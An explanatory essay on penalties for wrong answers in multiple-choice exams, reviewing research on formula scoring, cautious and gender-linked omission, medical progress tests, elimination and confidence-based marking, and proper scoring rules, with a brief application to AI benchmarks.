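Suppose that differences in knowledge, differences in omission tendency and luck all contribute to the variance of a set of scores, and that the three are unrelated. In this invented example, formula scoring removes nearly half of the luck but lets omission tendency in:

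| | Number-right scoring | Formula scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from knowledge | 70 | 70 |
| Variance from omission tendency | 0 | 20 |
| Variance from luck | 30 | 16 |
| Reliability | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Correlation of score with knowledge | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The penalty makes the scores much more reliable but slightly less correlated with knowledge. The correlation falls whenever differences in the tendency to omit answers add more variance than the penalty removes by reducing luck. If omission tendency had added only 10 units of variance in this example, the correlation would have risen to 0.85. Reliability is high in both cases, so a reliability coefficient cannot show whether the correlation rose or fell.

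Muijtjens and colleagues describe their result as this kind of trade-off, with formula scoring more reliable and number-right scoring less biased. Judging by their figures, the two effects could be close to balanced. With a standard deviation of 11%, the improvement in reliability corresponds to roughly 7 to 10 squared percentage points less variance from luck. A spread of about three percentage points in what individual students lost by choosing "don't know" would add that much back. The average loss was also about three points, so a spread of that size is plausible, though the calculation is approximate.

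Measuring validity directly requires an outside criterion, which fewer studies have. Andrà and Magnano report that Hakstian and Kansup, in 1975, found that formula-weighted scores on a test of mathematical reasoning were significantly less valid, and also less stable over time. Hakstian and Kansup concluded that the method was measuring an "additional trait" largely unrelated to the abilities they wanted to measure. They and others found no significant gain in reliability or validity when tests took the same amount of time. Formula-scoring methods required special training and considerably more testing time, which an examiner could otherwise use for more questions. Frary adds that candidates who agonize over whether to guess may not finish the paper, and their scores then will not reflect what they know about the last topics.

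One can also argue that willingness to answer belongs in the score. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge the view that knowledge is useful only if a student is willing to use it, and that a test of knowledge alone may measure too little. A medical school might reasonably want to know whether future doctors recognize the limits of their knowledge. But formula scoring measures this poorly, because a single total cannot show whether a student lost marks through ignorance, excessive caution or overconfidence.

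### Is formula scoring irrational?

Bar-Hillel and colleagues argue that formula scoring is a dominated practice, meaning that an available alternative, simply counting right answers, is better. They compare it with test-makers' habit of balancing the positions of correct answers so that, for instance, they do not fall too often in the middle. They argue that randomizing the positions works better.

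Their case against the penalty builds on the earlier result that answering a question never lowers a candidate's expected score. If all candidates answer every question, the penalty doesn't change their ranking. If some leave blanks, the penalty lowers the expected scores of those who have partial knowledge but don't use it. Either way, the test-maker would have done at least as well by telling everyone to answer every question.

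The best reply is that this argument leaves out the noise that Lord attributed to blind guessing. A candidate who omits a question instead of guessing blindly loses nothing on average, and the examiner gets a more accurate score. A Dutch study cited by Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues found that formula scoring may reduce random guessing to as little as 2% of questions, and the Maastricht experiment showed higher reliability as a result. Formula scoring can therefore be better in one important respect, reliability, even if it is worse in another and usually the wrong choice.

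Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or miss?*, fitted a model of test-taking to scores from the Turkish university entrance exam. They found that differences in candidates' attitudes to risk have little effect on their scores, so a higher penalty makes the exam more precise. The simulations in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* had also supported a high penalty. But when Budescu and Bo (2015) extended that framework to include candidates who misjudge their chances of being right, they concluded that penalties are harmful.

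Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *Cutoff Point in Multiple Choice Examinations*, imagine an examiner who draws 20 true-false questions from a large bank and wants to pass students who could answer more than 75% of the bank correctly. They compare scoring without a penalty to scoring that deducts one mark for each wrong answer, which is the formula-scoring penalty for two-option questions. To make the comparison fair, they set the pass marks so that a borderline student has a 25% chance of passing under either rule.

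A better student might be certain of 70% of the bank and know nothing about the rest, and so would get 85% right by answering everything. If this student's certainty is justified, the chance of passing is 76.5% with the penalty and 67.2% without it. The penalty helps because the student can pass by answering only the questions they know, while number-right scoring requires some successful guesses. Students who are about equally sure of every answer will answer nearly everything under both methods, so they don't get this advantage.

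Negative marking becomes a disadvantage when students are overconfident. If they are right on only 95% of the answers they feel certain about, they are more likely to pass under number-right scoring when they know about 80% to 90% of the question bank. Overconfident students stop too early because they believe they have already passed. Slight underconfidence does no harm, since students who are always right when they feel 95% sure still answer the same questions.

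These results also assume that students work out which questions to answer to maximize their chance of passing, which few could do in an exam. In one of Karlsson and Lunander's examples, a student who needs 14 marks is 90% sure of 18 answers and 55% sure of the other two. The student has a 73.4% chance of passing by answering the 18, but only a 51.4% chance by answering 16 of them. The case for number-right scoring is therefore strongest when examiners cannot rely on candidates to judge their own knowledge well, as in most exams.

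### Longer tests need penalties less

All this assumes that luck affects scores enough to be worth removing, which depends on the number of questions. The economist Alexis Direr has modeled which marks for wrong answers and omissions bring scores closest to candidates' true abilities. Luck affects weak candidates' scores when they answer, but when they leave blanks, the examiner cannot tell a candidate with partial knowledge from one with none.

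On a short test, luck is a greater problem than the information lost when candidates skip questions, so the best mark for an omission is positive, to encourage unsure candidates not to answer. On a longer test, luck averages out but omissions still leave out information, so the best mark for an omission becomes negative. Direr writes in *How to score a multiple choice test?*, a summary of the work from the Paris School of Economics, that encouraging everyone to answer is efficient only on tests of more than about 80 questions. In simulations, an examiner using either standard method, number-right or formula scoring, needed an average of 30% more questions to match the accuracy of the best rule.

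The published version, *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests* (2025), assumes that candidates are loss averse. Loss aversion generally makes scores more accurate, because cautious candidates skip questions they are unsure of even when the examiner gives less credit for a blank. Caution distorts scores in the medical-school studies, but on a short test it also removes some of the luck from guessing.

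Blind guessing adds less noise to scores on longer exams. With four options, each guess has a 1/4 chance of being right, so if a test taker guesses on all N questions, the fraction of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75/N). The standard deviation is half as large for a test taker who guesses blindly on a quarter of the questions and knows the answers to the rest.

| Number of questions | Noise from guessing on all of them (percentage points) | Noise from guessing on a quarter of them (percentage points) |
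|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

*Effect of Chance Success Due To Guessing on Error of Measurement* treats estimates of this kind as a minimum, because a real test has many other sources of error. A penalty for guessing doesn't reduce most of these, including the luck of which questions are on the test.

A lucky guesser can easily overtake a candidate who knows more on a 40-question exam, but this is unlikely on an AI benchmark with thousands of questions unless the two models are very close in ability. If two models each guess blindly on a quarter of a 1,000-question benchmark, luck adds a standard deviation of about one percentage point to the difference between their scores. Developers can reduce this by running each model several times and averaging its scores, if its guesses vary from run to run. Exam boards cannot do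 this because candidates would remember the questions.

The distortion from omission tendency does not shrink in this way. Suppose two models have identical knowledge, and on 30% of the questions both are unsure, with a 40% chance of being right if they answer. One answers these questions and the other abstains. Under formula scoring with four options, the model that answers gains an average of 0.2 marks on each, so it finishes six percentage points ahead on average. On a 40-question test, luck on the uncertain questions has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, about as large as the gap. On 1,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points, while the gap is still six. A longer benchmark therefore gives a more precise measure of a gap that comes entirely from the models' different willingness to answer.

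Lord's argument therefore gives little support for penalties on large benchmarks. It supports them more on small, very hard multiple-choice benchmarks where models can only guess at many questions, similar to the difficult exams for which Frary would consider formula scoring. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, a developer who only wants to rank models accurately by knowledge would do better to require an answer to every question. Penalizing errors there would need another justification, such as the harm that confident mistakes do.

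## Whom does negative marking disadvantage?

How many marks a candidate loses by being reluctant to answer depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose two candidates with equal knowledge sit an exam of 100 questions with four options each. Both are certain of 50 answers, can narrow another 30 questions down to two options, and have no idea about the other 20. The bolder candidate leaves only those 20 blank and can expect to get half of the 30 doubtful ones right. The cautious candidate answers only the 50 certain ones.

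| Penalty for a wrong answer | Bolder candidate's expected score | Cautious candidate's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 50 |
| 1/3 (formula scoring) | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 |

Under formula scoring, the cautious candidate can expect ten marks fewer than the bolder one. The gap would be larger with no penalty if the cautious candidate still left questions blank, but neither candidate would have a reason to, and both could expect 70 marks by answering everything. If a wrong answer loses a full mark, the doubtful answers gain nothing on average, so the two can expect equal scores. If it loses three marks, as under the 75% threshold that Kalai and colleagues suggest for AI benchmarks, the bolder candidate does much worse. Researchers have mostly studied exams with penalties close to those of formula scoring, where cautious candidates lose marks.

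### Why people withhold good answers

The 1954 study "Who is penalized by the penalty for guessing?", by Sherriffs and Boomer, found that formula scoring handicapped students whose answers to a personality test suggested introversion, anxiety and low self-esteem. According to *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* (Leite-Mendes, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), this held even among students with equal knowledge of the course. The anxious students left more questions blank, including some they could have answered correctly.

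Candidates may leave a question blank even when answering would raise their expected score, because of risk aversion, loss aversion or low confidence. A risk-averse candidate prefers a guaranteed score to a gamble with the same average, or even a slightly higher one. Risk aversion is a weak reason for leaving blanks over a whole exam, because good and bad luck on separate questions largely cancel out. Candidates who consider each question on its own may not notice this.

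Loss-averse candidates want a higher chance of being right before they answer. If losing a mark feels twice as bad as gaining one feels good, a deduction of 1/3 counts as 2/3, and the threshold for answering, L/(1 + L) for a deduction of L, rises from 25% to 40%. On a four-option question, such a candidate will guess after eliminating two options but not after eliminating one.

Candidates with low confidence underestimate their chance of being right. Someone with a 50% chance who believes it is only 20% will leave the question blank, even if they apply the correct threshold of 25% for answering.

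These causes have different remedies. Practice in judging one's own knowledge could help underconfident candidates, and giving marks for blanks instead of deducting them for errors might help loss-averse ones, but neither remedy is likely to help the other group. If blanks and errors score the same, none of the three causes gives a candidate a good reason to leave a question blank.

### What happened when medical students lost the option to abstain

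A large study used a change in the Dutch medical progress test. Until 2022, the test used formula scoring and offered a question mark as its "don't know" option. The medical schools then switched to an adaptive test without that option. A computer chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers and estimates the student's ability from which answers are right and how hard the questions are.

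*The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) linked the results of 5,914 students at seven medical schools. Each had taken at least two of the old tests in 2021–22 and at least three of the adaptive tests between May 2022 and May 2023. The study compared each student with others at the same stage of training and examined whether question mark use on the old tests predicted performance on the adaptive ones, after adjusting for the old score.

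| Year of study | Students | Correlation between old and new scores | Effect of question mark use on new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,067 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1,017 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 415 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2,615 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The last column is in standard deviations. If two first-year students had equal scores on the old test but one used the question mark one standard deviation more, that student could expect to score nearly half a standard deviation higher on the adaptive test.

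This would not happen if students had used the question mark only when they knew nothing. Suppose that on 200 four-option questions, one student gets 100 right and 60 wrong and leaves 40 blank, while another gets 85 right and 15 wrong and leaves 100 blank. Both have a formula score of 80. If they fill their blanks with blind guesses, both can expect 110 right answers. The student with more blanks can expect more right answers than the other only if they know something about the questions they left blank.

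Random error in the old scores is also unlikely to explain the effect. Students who answered more questions generally did better on both tests, so adjusting imperfectly for ability would tend to make blanks look like a sign of weakness. Van Wijk and colleagues found the opposite. But other differences between the tests may have contributed. Students could move freely between questions on the old test, whereas they had to answer each one as it came on the adaptive test.

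The effect was about half as large in year 5 as in year 1, but the study compared different groups of students rather than following one group for five years. The researchers had expected the change to most affect junior students, who choose the question mark more often, have less practice with it and may be less sure of their knowledge. The pandemic affected which students they could include. The main analysis left out unsupervised tests, but including them gave similar results.

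The pattern became less clear when the researchers statistically clustered students by their scores and question mark use. They found four clusters in each of years 1, 2 and 5, six in year 4 and none in year 3. Within the clusters, students who used the question mark more usually had better adaptive scores in years 1 and 2, but worse ones in year 5. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest that senior students may have learned to use the question mark strategically to hide gaps in their knowledge, though they call such explanations speculative.

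A trend across a whole group can reverse within each of its parts, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. One cluster of 236 fifth-year students helps show how this could happen here. They left far fewer blanks than average and scored 0.33 standard deviations above the mean on the old test, but 0.10 below it on the adaptive test. Compared with the rest of the year, their readiness to answer seems to have raised their old scores. The reversal within the clusters is weaker evidence than the trend across each whole year, because the method used the adaptive scores to form the clusters, and grouping people by the result being explained can distort the trend within each group.

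*The don't know option in progress testing* (Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier experiment that estimated how much abstention affects scores on a single test. In it, 337 Dutch doctors training in radiology answered 100 true-false questions under formula scoring with a "don't know" option, then another 100 under number-right scoring. They were randomly divided into two groups, which took the halves of the test in opposite order.

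After Ravesloot and colleagues accounted for length of training, gender and group, the number-right score explained 27% of the variance in formula scores. Use of "don't know", together with its different effect on men and women, explained another 8%. They treat that 8% as construct-irrelevant variance and say it matters more than half as much as knowledge. They are comparing the square roots of the two percentages, but 8% itself is less than a third of 27%.

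The 8% may also overestimate the effect of caution. The number-right half measured knowledge imperfectly, with an average reliability of only 0.62 within each year of training. A doctor who happened to know less about the questions in the formula-scored half would have chosen "don't know" more often and also scored lower, without being more cautious. Random error may therefore have exaggerated this effect, although it would probably have hidden part of the effect in the Dutch students.

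Neither study measured attitudes to risk directly. Leite-Mendes and colleagues measured them with a questionnaire for medical students in Porto, then compared the answers with two earlier exams. Each exam included 100 true-false questions under formula scoring, of which students left an average of 37 blank in immunology and 36 in microbiology. General willingness to take risks did not correlate statistically significantly with the number of blanks in either exam.

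This result does not rule out a modest effect. In immunology, the data were compatible with students leaving up to one fewer question blank for every extra point on the risk scale, which ran from 6 to 36. The students also answered the questionnaire about four months after the exams, and in both exams the questions without penalties were worth more marks than those with penalties.

The researchers did find a link with aversion to ambiguity in medicine, which they measured by students' reluctance to have a hypothetical cancer screening test with uncertain benefits. In immunology, students with middling scores on this measure left fewer blanks and got more answers right than those at either extreme. There was no such pattern in microbiology. The immunology result could be a coincidence, because the study tested several scales against several outcomes and fitted curves where the data appeared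 to follow them.

### Men and women

Economists have mainly studied whether penalties put women at a disadvantage. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) tried to separate the possible causes by giving 406 people 20 four-option history questions from SAT practice tests. Some participants lost a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer, and others lost nothing. Even with the penalty, a blind guess gained 1/16 of a mark on average, so skipping a question never raised the expected score.

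Participants then chose whether to accept 20 gambles with the same payoffs as the questions but with known odds. Finally, they had to answer all 20 history questions and say how likely each answer was to be right. This gave Baldiga separate measures of risk tolerance, knowledge and confidence.

In the experiment reported in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), all but one of the 102 participants answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. With the penalty, women skipped an average of 2.84 questions and men 1.57. Women and men were about equally confident when their answers were equally good, so low confidence did not explain the difference. Women accepted fewer risky gambles, but the published version of the paper attributes less than half of the gap in skipped questions to attitudes to risk. Among participants with similar confidence and tolerance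 for risk, a woman was still about a third more likely than a man to skip a given question.

The effect on scores was small. On the 20-question test, women scored nearly half a mark less than men who got the same number right when forced to answer, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

*Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2019) reports a much larger experiment, which used 9,906 papers from a real mathematics contest for pupils aged 10 to 17 in Madrid. A right answer earned five points and a wrong one nothing. A blank earned nothing on the first 13 questions but one point on the last 12. Each question had five options, so the point for a blank made answering worthwhile only above a 20% chance of being right, the same threshold as under formula scoring. A pupil who could rule out even one option would still have scored more on average by answering.

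Even on the first part, girls left more questions blank than boys, by 0.17 standard deviations, and the reward widened this gap by another 0.14. Girls already scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than boys, and the reward increased this difference by 0.05. It also moved girls down about ten more places, on average, in rankings of roughly a thousand pupils. The gap in blanks was larger among older pupils and those better at mathematics.

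Removing the penalty for wrong answers can reduce the gender gap in skipped questions without eliminating it. Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that a gender-neutral rule must score blanks and errors alike, but girls still left more blanks than boys in the first part of their test, which already scored them that way. Baldiga describes a similar result from Jerusalem, where Ben-Shakhar and Sinai found that girls skipped more questions than boys even with no penalty and explicit instructions to guess.

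The Madrid study identifies risk aversion as the main reason for the gender gap, although girls also reported less confidence. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because of how the study measured risk aversion. Pupils chose one of five descriptions of when they had answered questions, ranging from "when I was absolutely sure" to "always". This is close to asking how many questions they had left blank, so the responses should explain the number of blanks well. An underconfident pupil could also have chosen a more cautious description.

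Results from Turkish university entrance exams suggest that confidence in particular subjects also matters. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* (2021) found that women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track but not in other tracks. In the quantitative track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on difficult questions, but women skipped fewer literature questions than men. A general dislike of risk would not easily explain this reversal. Students' assessments of their own ability explained part of the gap.

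Chile removed penalties for wrong answers from its high-stakes national college entrance exam. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) found that the change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. The change also narrowed gender gaps in scores, mainly among high-performing candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

An experiment in Spain suggested the opposite. For *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Perrone and Funk (2016) gave more than 500 undergraduates a final exam in microeconomics with penalties on only one of its two parts, and randomly varied which questions carried them. Women did better than men on both parts, and by a wider margin on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. Able students did relatively better with negative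 marking, and more of them were women.

Some of that larger lead could come from the arithmetic. If everyone answers every question, formula scoring widens the gaps between candidates. On a four-option test, a lead of ten right answers becomes a lead of 13⅓ marks, because the weaker candidate also loses more marks for errors. A group that knows more can therefore gain a larger lead under penalties even if its members are somewhat too cautious. The Spanish result shows that penalties need not leave women worse off overall, but caution may still have lowered their scores.

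Estimates of the effect on scores are mostly small. Akyol and colleagues found that women taking the Turkish entrance exam were significantly more risk averse than men, but that this had little effect on their scores. But Baldiga cites Tannenbaum's analysis of the 2001 mathematics SAT, which found that skipped questions could explain up to 40% of the gender gap in scores. In medicine, *The don't know option in progress testing* found no net disadvantage for women, and the Porto study found no link between gender and blanks. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* found no significant difference on its single-answer tests. However, it cites eight years of results from true-false medical exams with an abstain option, in which men did much better.

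In several of these studies, stronger test-takers seemed to lose more through caution. In Chile, scores changed most among high performers, and in Madrid the gender gap in blank answers was largest among the best pupils. Ravesloot and colleagues found that using "don't know" lowered doctors' scores more if they were more knowledgeable. They suggest that these doctors had more partial knowledge that went unused when they didn't answer. A small average effect can therefore matter a great deal in exams that select only high scorers.

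### The same rule as a loss or a gain

If loss aversion keeps people from answering, changing how an exam presents its rule might help. Espinosa and Gardeazabal showed that risk-averse candidates should leave more blanks under a penalty for errors than under an equivalent reward for blanks. Iriberri and Rey-Biel cite this work and therefore regard their contest as a relatively mild test of the problem.

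However, *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* reports that thinking about losses can make people guess more. In three experiments, participants were more willing to guess when they expected a low grade or when the scoring rule made them think in terms of possible losses. The first two experiments asked how certain people would want to be before answering in hypothetical exams, and the third confirmed the results with a task more like a real test.

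This fits prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain but take risks to escape a loss. A student who hopes for 60 marks but expects 45 may see each blank as accepting a loss, and so prefer to guess. Similarly, a rule that starts everyone with full marks and subtracts for both blanks and errors could encourage guessing, because each blank becomes a certain loss.

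Evidence from real exams is mixed. In a field experiment by Krawczyk (2011), which Baldiga summarizes, framing a microeconomics question as a chance to gain marks rather than to lose them had no effect on whether students answered. Leite-Mendes and colleagues report that medical students in a study by Harden and colleagues (1976) left more questions blank when examiners emphasized that the penalty was severe.

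In Baldiga's experiment, the way the test was presented affected how many questions people skipped about as much as gender did. Some participants with the penalty heard a description of the SAT subject tests before starting and saw their points converted to an SAT-style scale. They skipped an average of 1.6 questions, compared with 2.9 for participants who were told only that they would answer history questions. Baldiga had expected the added pressure to widen the gender gap, but it did not. She suggests that the SAT label may have reminded people of the advice to guess after eliminating an option.

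### Is knowing when not to answer a skill?

Ravesloot and colleagues accept that differences in the use of "don't know" are relevant to the score if a medical exam is meant to test whether doctors recognize the limits of their knowledge. They also report that two groups of experts cited the Maastricht experiment but gave opposite advice about progress tests. Swanson and colleagues recommended against formula scoring, while McHarg and colleagues recommended it because it made scores more reliable.

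The argument for rewarding abstention is strongest when it is based on which questions people leave blank rather than how many. In the radiology experiment, women chose "don't know" about three percentage points more often than men with similar training and knowledge. But each extra percentage point of "don't know" answers lowered women's formula scores by only 0.25 points, compared with 0.39 for men. The researchers infer that women were better at judging which questions to skip, and that this made up for their greater caution.

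Van Wijk and colleagues found a similar contrast between two clusters of first-year students. Both used the question mark more than average and did about equally well on the adaptive test, but one scored 0.45 standard deviations below the mean on the old test and the other 0.21 below. The researchers suggest that the higher-scoring cluster used the question mark more effectively. Using it effectively could be the skill that medical schools want to reward, although differences in knowledge between the two tests could also have contributed to the gap.

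Formula scoring is a poor way to teach students when to stay silent. On a four-option question, answering raises a student's expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. A student who is 30% sure of a drug dose should therefore answer, even though a doctor who is equally unsure should look it up. Students who show sensible clinical caution by leaving the question blank lose marks on average.

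Leite-Mendes and colleagues make the opposite objection, that doctors often have to act on incomplete information, so an exam should not discourage them from using partial knowledge. Both objections can be right, because the right confidence threshold depends on the decision. A doctor choosing which test to order first can act with less certainty than one deciding whether to operate.

According to van Wijk and colleagues, schools that want to measure how students' knowledge grows may get more valid scores by dropping formula scoring. Schools that also want to develop students' judgment of their own knowledge could keep it or ask students how sure they are of each answer. For schools that keep formula scoring, the researchers recommend training students in how it works and monitoring those whose test-taking habits put them at risk of low marks.

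### Which exams have dropped penalties

The United States has largely moved away from negative marking in its best-known admission tests. The College Board stopped deducting a quarter of a mark for wrong answers on its Advanced Placement exams in 2011 and on the SAT in 2016. In 2019, Iriberri and Rey-Biel also listed the GRE and the US medical licensing exam among tests that give wrong answers and blanks the same score.

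The Dutch medical schools dropped the question mark for a different reason. Their stated aim was a more efficient and reliable test, and the adaptive format made the option unnecessary. The old test gave junior students many questions that nobody expected them to be able to answer, whereas an adaptive test can give them easier ones. In May 2022 the schools tried the adaptive test alongside the old one with 1,432 students, found a correlation of 0.83 between the scores, and then adopted it nationally. The change also made the test fairer to cautious students.

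Leite-Mendes and colleagues point out that luck tends to even out over the years in a course with many exams, as it does in a long test. But a student who is too cautious may lose marks in every exam.

Large exams elsewhere have kept penalties for wrong answers. Iriberri and Rey-Biel cite Spain's MIR, the exam for entry to specialist medical training, which still scored errors and blanks differently in 2019. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams also deduct marks for errors.

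## Do finer marking schemes do better than a fixed penalty?

With a fixed penalty, a candidate can only answer a question or leave it blank. Someone who has narrowed the question to two options and someone who has no idea may both leave it blank and score zero. Exam designers have tried to distinguish these candidates by letting them cross out options, rate their confidence or give each option a probability.

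### Crossing out wrong options

In elimination testing, which Coombs, Milholland and Womer proposed in 1956, candidates cross out the options they believe are wrong. On a question with n options, each wrong option they cross out earns 1/(n − 1) of a mark, but crossing out the correct one loses a full mark.

Suppose a student facing five options is sure that C, D and E are wrong but cannot choose between A and B. Crossing out those three earns 3/4 of a mark for certain. If the student also crosses out B, the score is 1 if A is correct and −1/4 if B is, an average of 3/8.

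Crossing out an option that has probability p of being correct changes the expected score by

(1 − p)/(n − 1) − p = (1 − np)/(n − 1)

This is positive when p is below 1/n. With five options, students should cross out everything they give less than a 20% chance and keep the rest. A student who gives A a 55% chance and B a 45% chance should still keep both, which earns 0.75 marks, because crossing out B as well would earn an average of 0.44.

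This rule tends to produce higher average scores than negative marking, so an examiner who adopts it may have to raise the pass mark. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, therefore tested a stricter version devised by Arnold and Arnold. It gives less credit for partial knowledge and charges the same penalty for every answer that eliminates the correct option. The marks for a five-option question are:

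| Options kept | Original rule, correct option kept | Original rule, correct option crossed out | Stricter rule, correct option kept | Stricter rule, correct option crossed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | −1/2 | 3/8 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −3/4 | 1/6 | −1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | −1 | 1/16 | −1/4 |

Under the stricter rule, a student torn evenly between A and B gets 3/8 for keeping both, the same as the average mark from guessing between them. But a student who thinks one option is even slightly more likely has no reason to report doubt. If a student keeps k options with a combined probability q of including the correct one, the expected mark is (nq/k − 1)/(n − 1). This depends on q/k, the average probability of the options kept, which is highest when the student keeps only the most likely option. A student who leans 55% to 45% can expect 0.44 marks from choosing A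 and 0.375 from keeping both. The stricter rule therefore has the same best strategy as formula scoring, and its advantage is that cautious students can take a small certain mark instead of leaving a blank.

Vanderoost and colleagues tried elimination marking in real exams with 683 medical students at KU Leuven in Belgium. First-year master's students took pediatrics with elimination marking and gynecology with negative marking, and second-year students did the reverse. Under elimination marking, almost all students expressed doubt at least once, and on average they did so on 15% to 19% of the questions. The share of blanks was about 5 percentage points lower than under negative marking, and the share of answers naming a single option was about 11 points lower. The drop in single-option answers suggests less guessing, but as the researchers acknowledge, cautious students may also have kept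 a second option when they were fairly sure of the first.

In gynecology, women left more blanks than men under negative marking but slightly fewer under elimination. Students also reported less stress under elimination, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale against 3.6 for negative marking. However, only 27% returned the questionnaire, and when asked to compare the two methods directly, respondents were neutral about which was more stressful. They strongly agreed that elimination took longer.

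The researchers found no significant effect on grades after adjusting for students' grade averages and other factors. That test was weak because their model let the effect vary with grade average, but they tested it only for a student whose average was zero. For a student with a typical average of 70%, their coefficients imply scores 0.3 to 1.1 points lower under elimination, in exams where the mean was about 14. The year groups also differed, so the scoring may not have caused the lower scores. The result still suggests that the stricter rule avoided grade inflation.

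The study did not measure reliability, and earlier experiments with the original rule gave mixed results. Some students and teachers also objected to giving partial marks to someone who had failed to rule out a dangerous treatment.

### Rating confidence as low, medium or high

Confidence-based marking asks candidates to choose an answer and then say how sure they are of it. The physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin introduced the best-known version at University College London (UCL) in 1994, initially to improve medical students' study habits. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (1995), set out these marks:

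| Confidence | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark if the chance of being right is p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | p |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| High | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 |

Medium confidence has a higher expected score than low when 4p − 2 > p, or when p is above 2/3. High has a higher expected score than medium when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, or when p is above 4/5. A student who is 70% sure can expect 0.7 marks from low confidence, 0.8 from medium and 0.3 from high. A blank earns nothing, so a low-confidence answer never has a lower expected score than a blank.

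Each step up in confidence level works like a separate penalty. Moving from low to medium gains one mark if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, which is equivalent to answering with a penalty of L = 2 and a threshold of 2/3. Moving from medium to high gains one more mark or loses four more, equivalent to L = 4 and a threshold of 4/5. A high-confidence answer is therefore scored like three answers to the same question, with penalties of 0, 2 and 4.

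A small change to the marks can remove the incentive to report confidence honestly. In *Confidence-Based Marking*, Gardner-Medwin describes a scheme used elsewhere that deducted 1, 2 and 3 marks for errors instead of 0, 2 and 6. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected mark of c(2p − 1) at confidence level c, so students should always claim high confidence if p is above one half and leave a blank if it is below. Students who honestly reported low or medium confidence lost marks relative to those who worked this out.

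UCL students mostly used the levels well. In an early trial of 107 anonymous practice sessions with true-false questions, they got 56% of answers right at low confidence, 71% at medium and 83% at high, each within the range where that level gives the highest expected mark. A later comparison of 331 students found no significant difference between men and women in accuracy at any level. Both groups were more cautious in exams than in practice. These students had used the scheme extensively before their exams, so the result may not hold for beginners.

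Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, compared confidence marks with number-right scores in 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-false questions and more than 300 students. Average reliability was 0.924 for confidence marks and 0.887 for number-right scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an examiner would need 55% more questions to reach the same reliability with number-right scoring.

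Some of that improvement could come from consistent differences in how well students judge their confidence. To check, Gardner-Medwin split each exam into odd- and even-numbered questions. Confidence marks on one half predicted the number of right answers on the other half with a correlation of 0.829, compared with 0.814 for number-right scores. This is good evidence that confidence ratings contain extra information about what students know. But an examiner could expect the same gain from adding about a quarter more questions to the half used for prediction, well under the 55% estimated from reliability.

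The analysis also raised the scores of students whose confidence was poorly calibrated, by marking their answers as if they had chosen the best confidence level for their actual accuracy. This correction added more than two percentage points on 18% of papers for underconfidence and on 3% for overconfidence. Some students therefore still lost marks by being too cautious, even after practice. The scheme's reported advantage includes the effect of this correction, which an ordinary examiner might not make.

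### Giving every option a probability

Probability marking removes the fixed levels by letting a candidate divide 100% among the options. The score depends on the percentage given to the correct one. Massengill and Shuford credit several people with independently developing suitable scoring rules in the 1960s, including Masanao Toda in Japan, Thornton Roby in the United States, and Robert van Naerssen and Bruno de Finetti in Europe. De Finetti applied the idea to test questions in a 1965 paper on levels of partial knowledge.

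The obvious rule, giving marks in proportion to the probability on the correct option, fails. A student who gives A 70% and B 30% would score more on average by putting everything on A. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the reported probabilities and option i is correct, the two most common proper rules are

Quadratic score = 2rᵢ − (r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

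Logarithmic score = ln rᵢ

For the quadratic rule, suppose the candidate believes the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and reports r₁, r₂ and so on. The expected score is the sum of the pⱼ² minus the sum of the (rⱼ − pⱼ)². Only the second sum depends on the reports, and it is zero only when every report matches the belief. For the logarithmic rule with two options, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p.

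The next table gives expected scores for a student who believes that A has a 70% chance of being correct and B a 30% chance. Under all three rules, a correct answer given with certainty scores 1 and an even split scores 0.

| Probability the student reports for A | Proportional rule | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0 | −0.10 |
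| 99% | 0.39 | −0.18 | −1.00 |
| 100% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −∞ |

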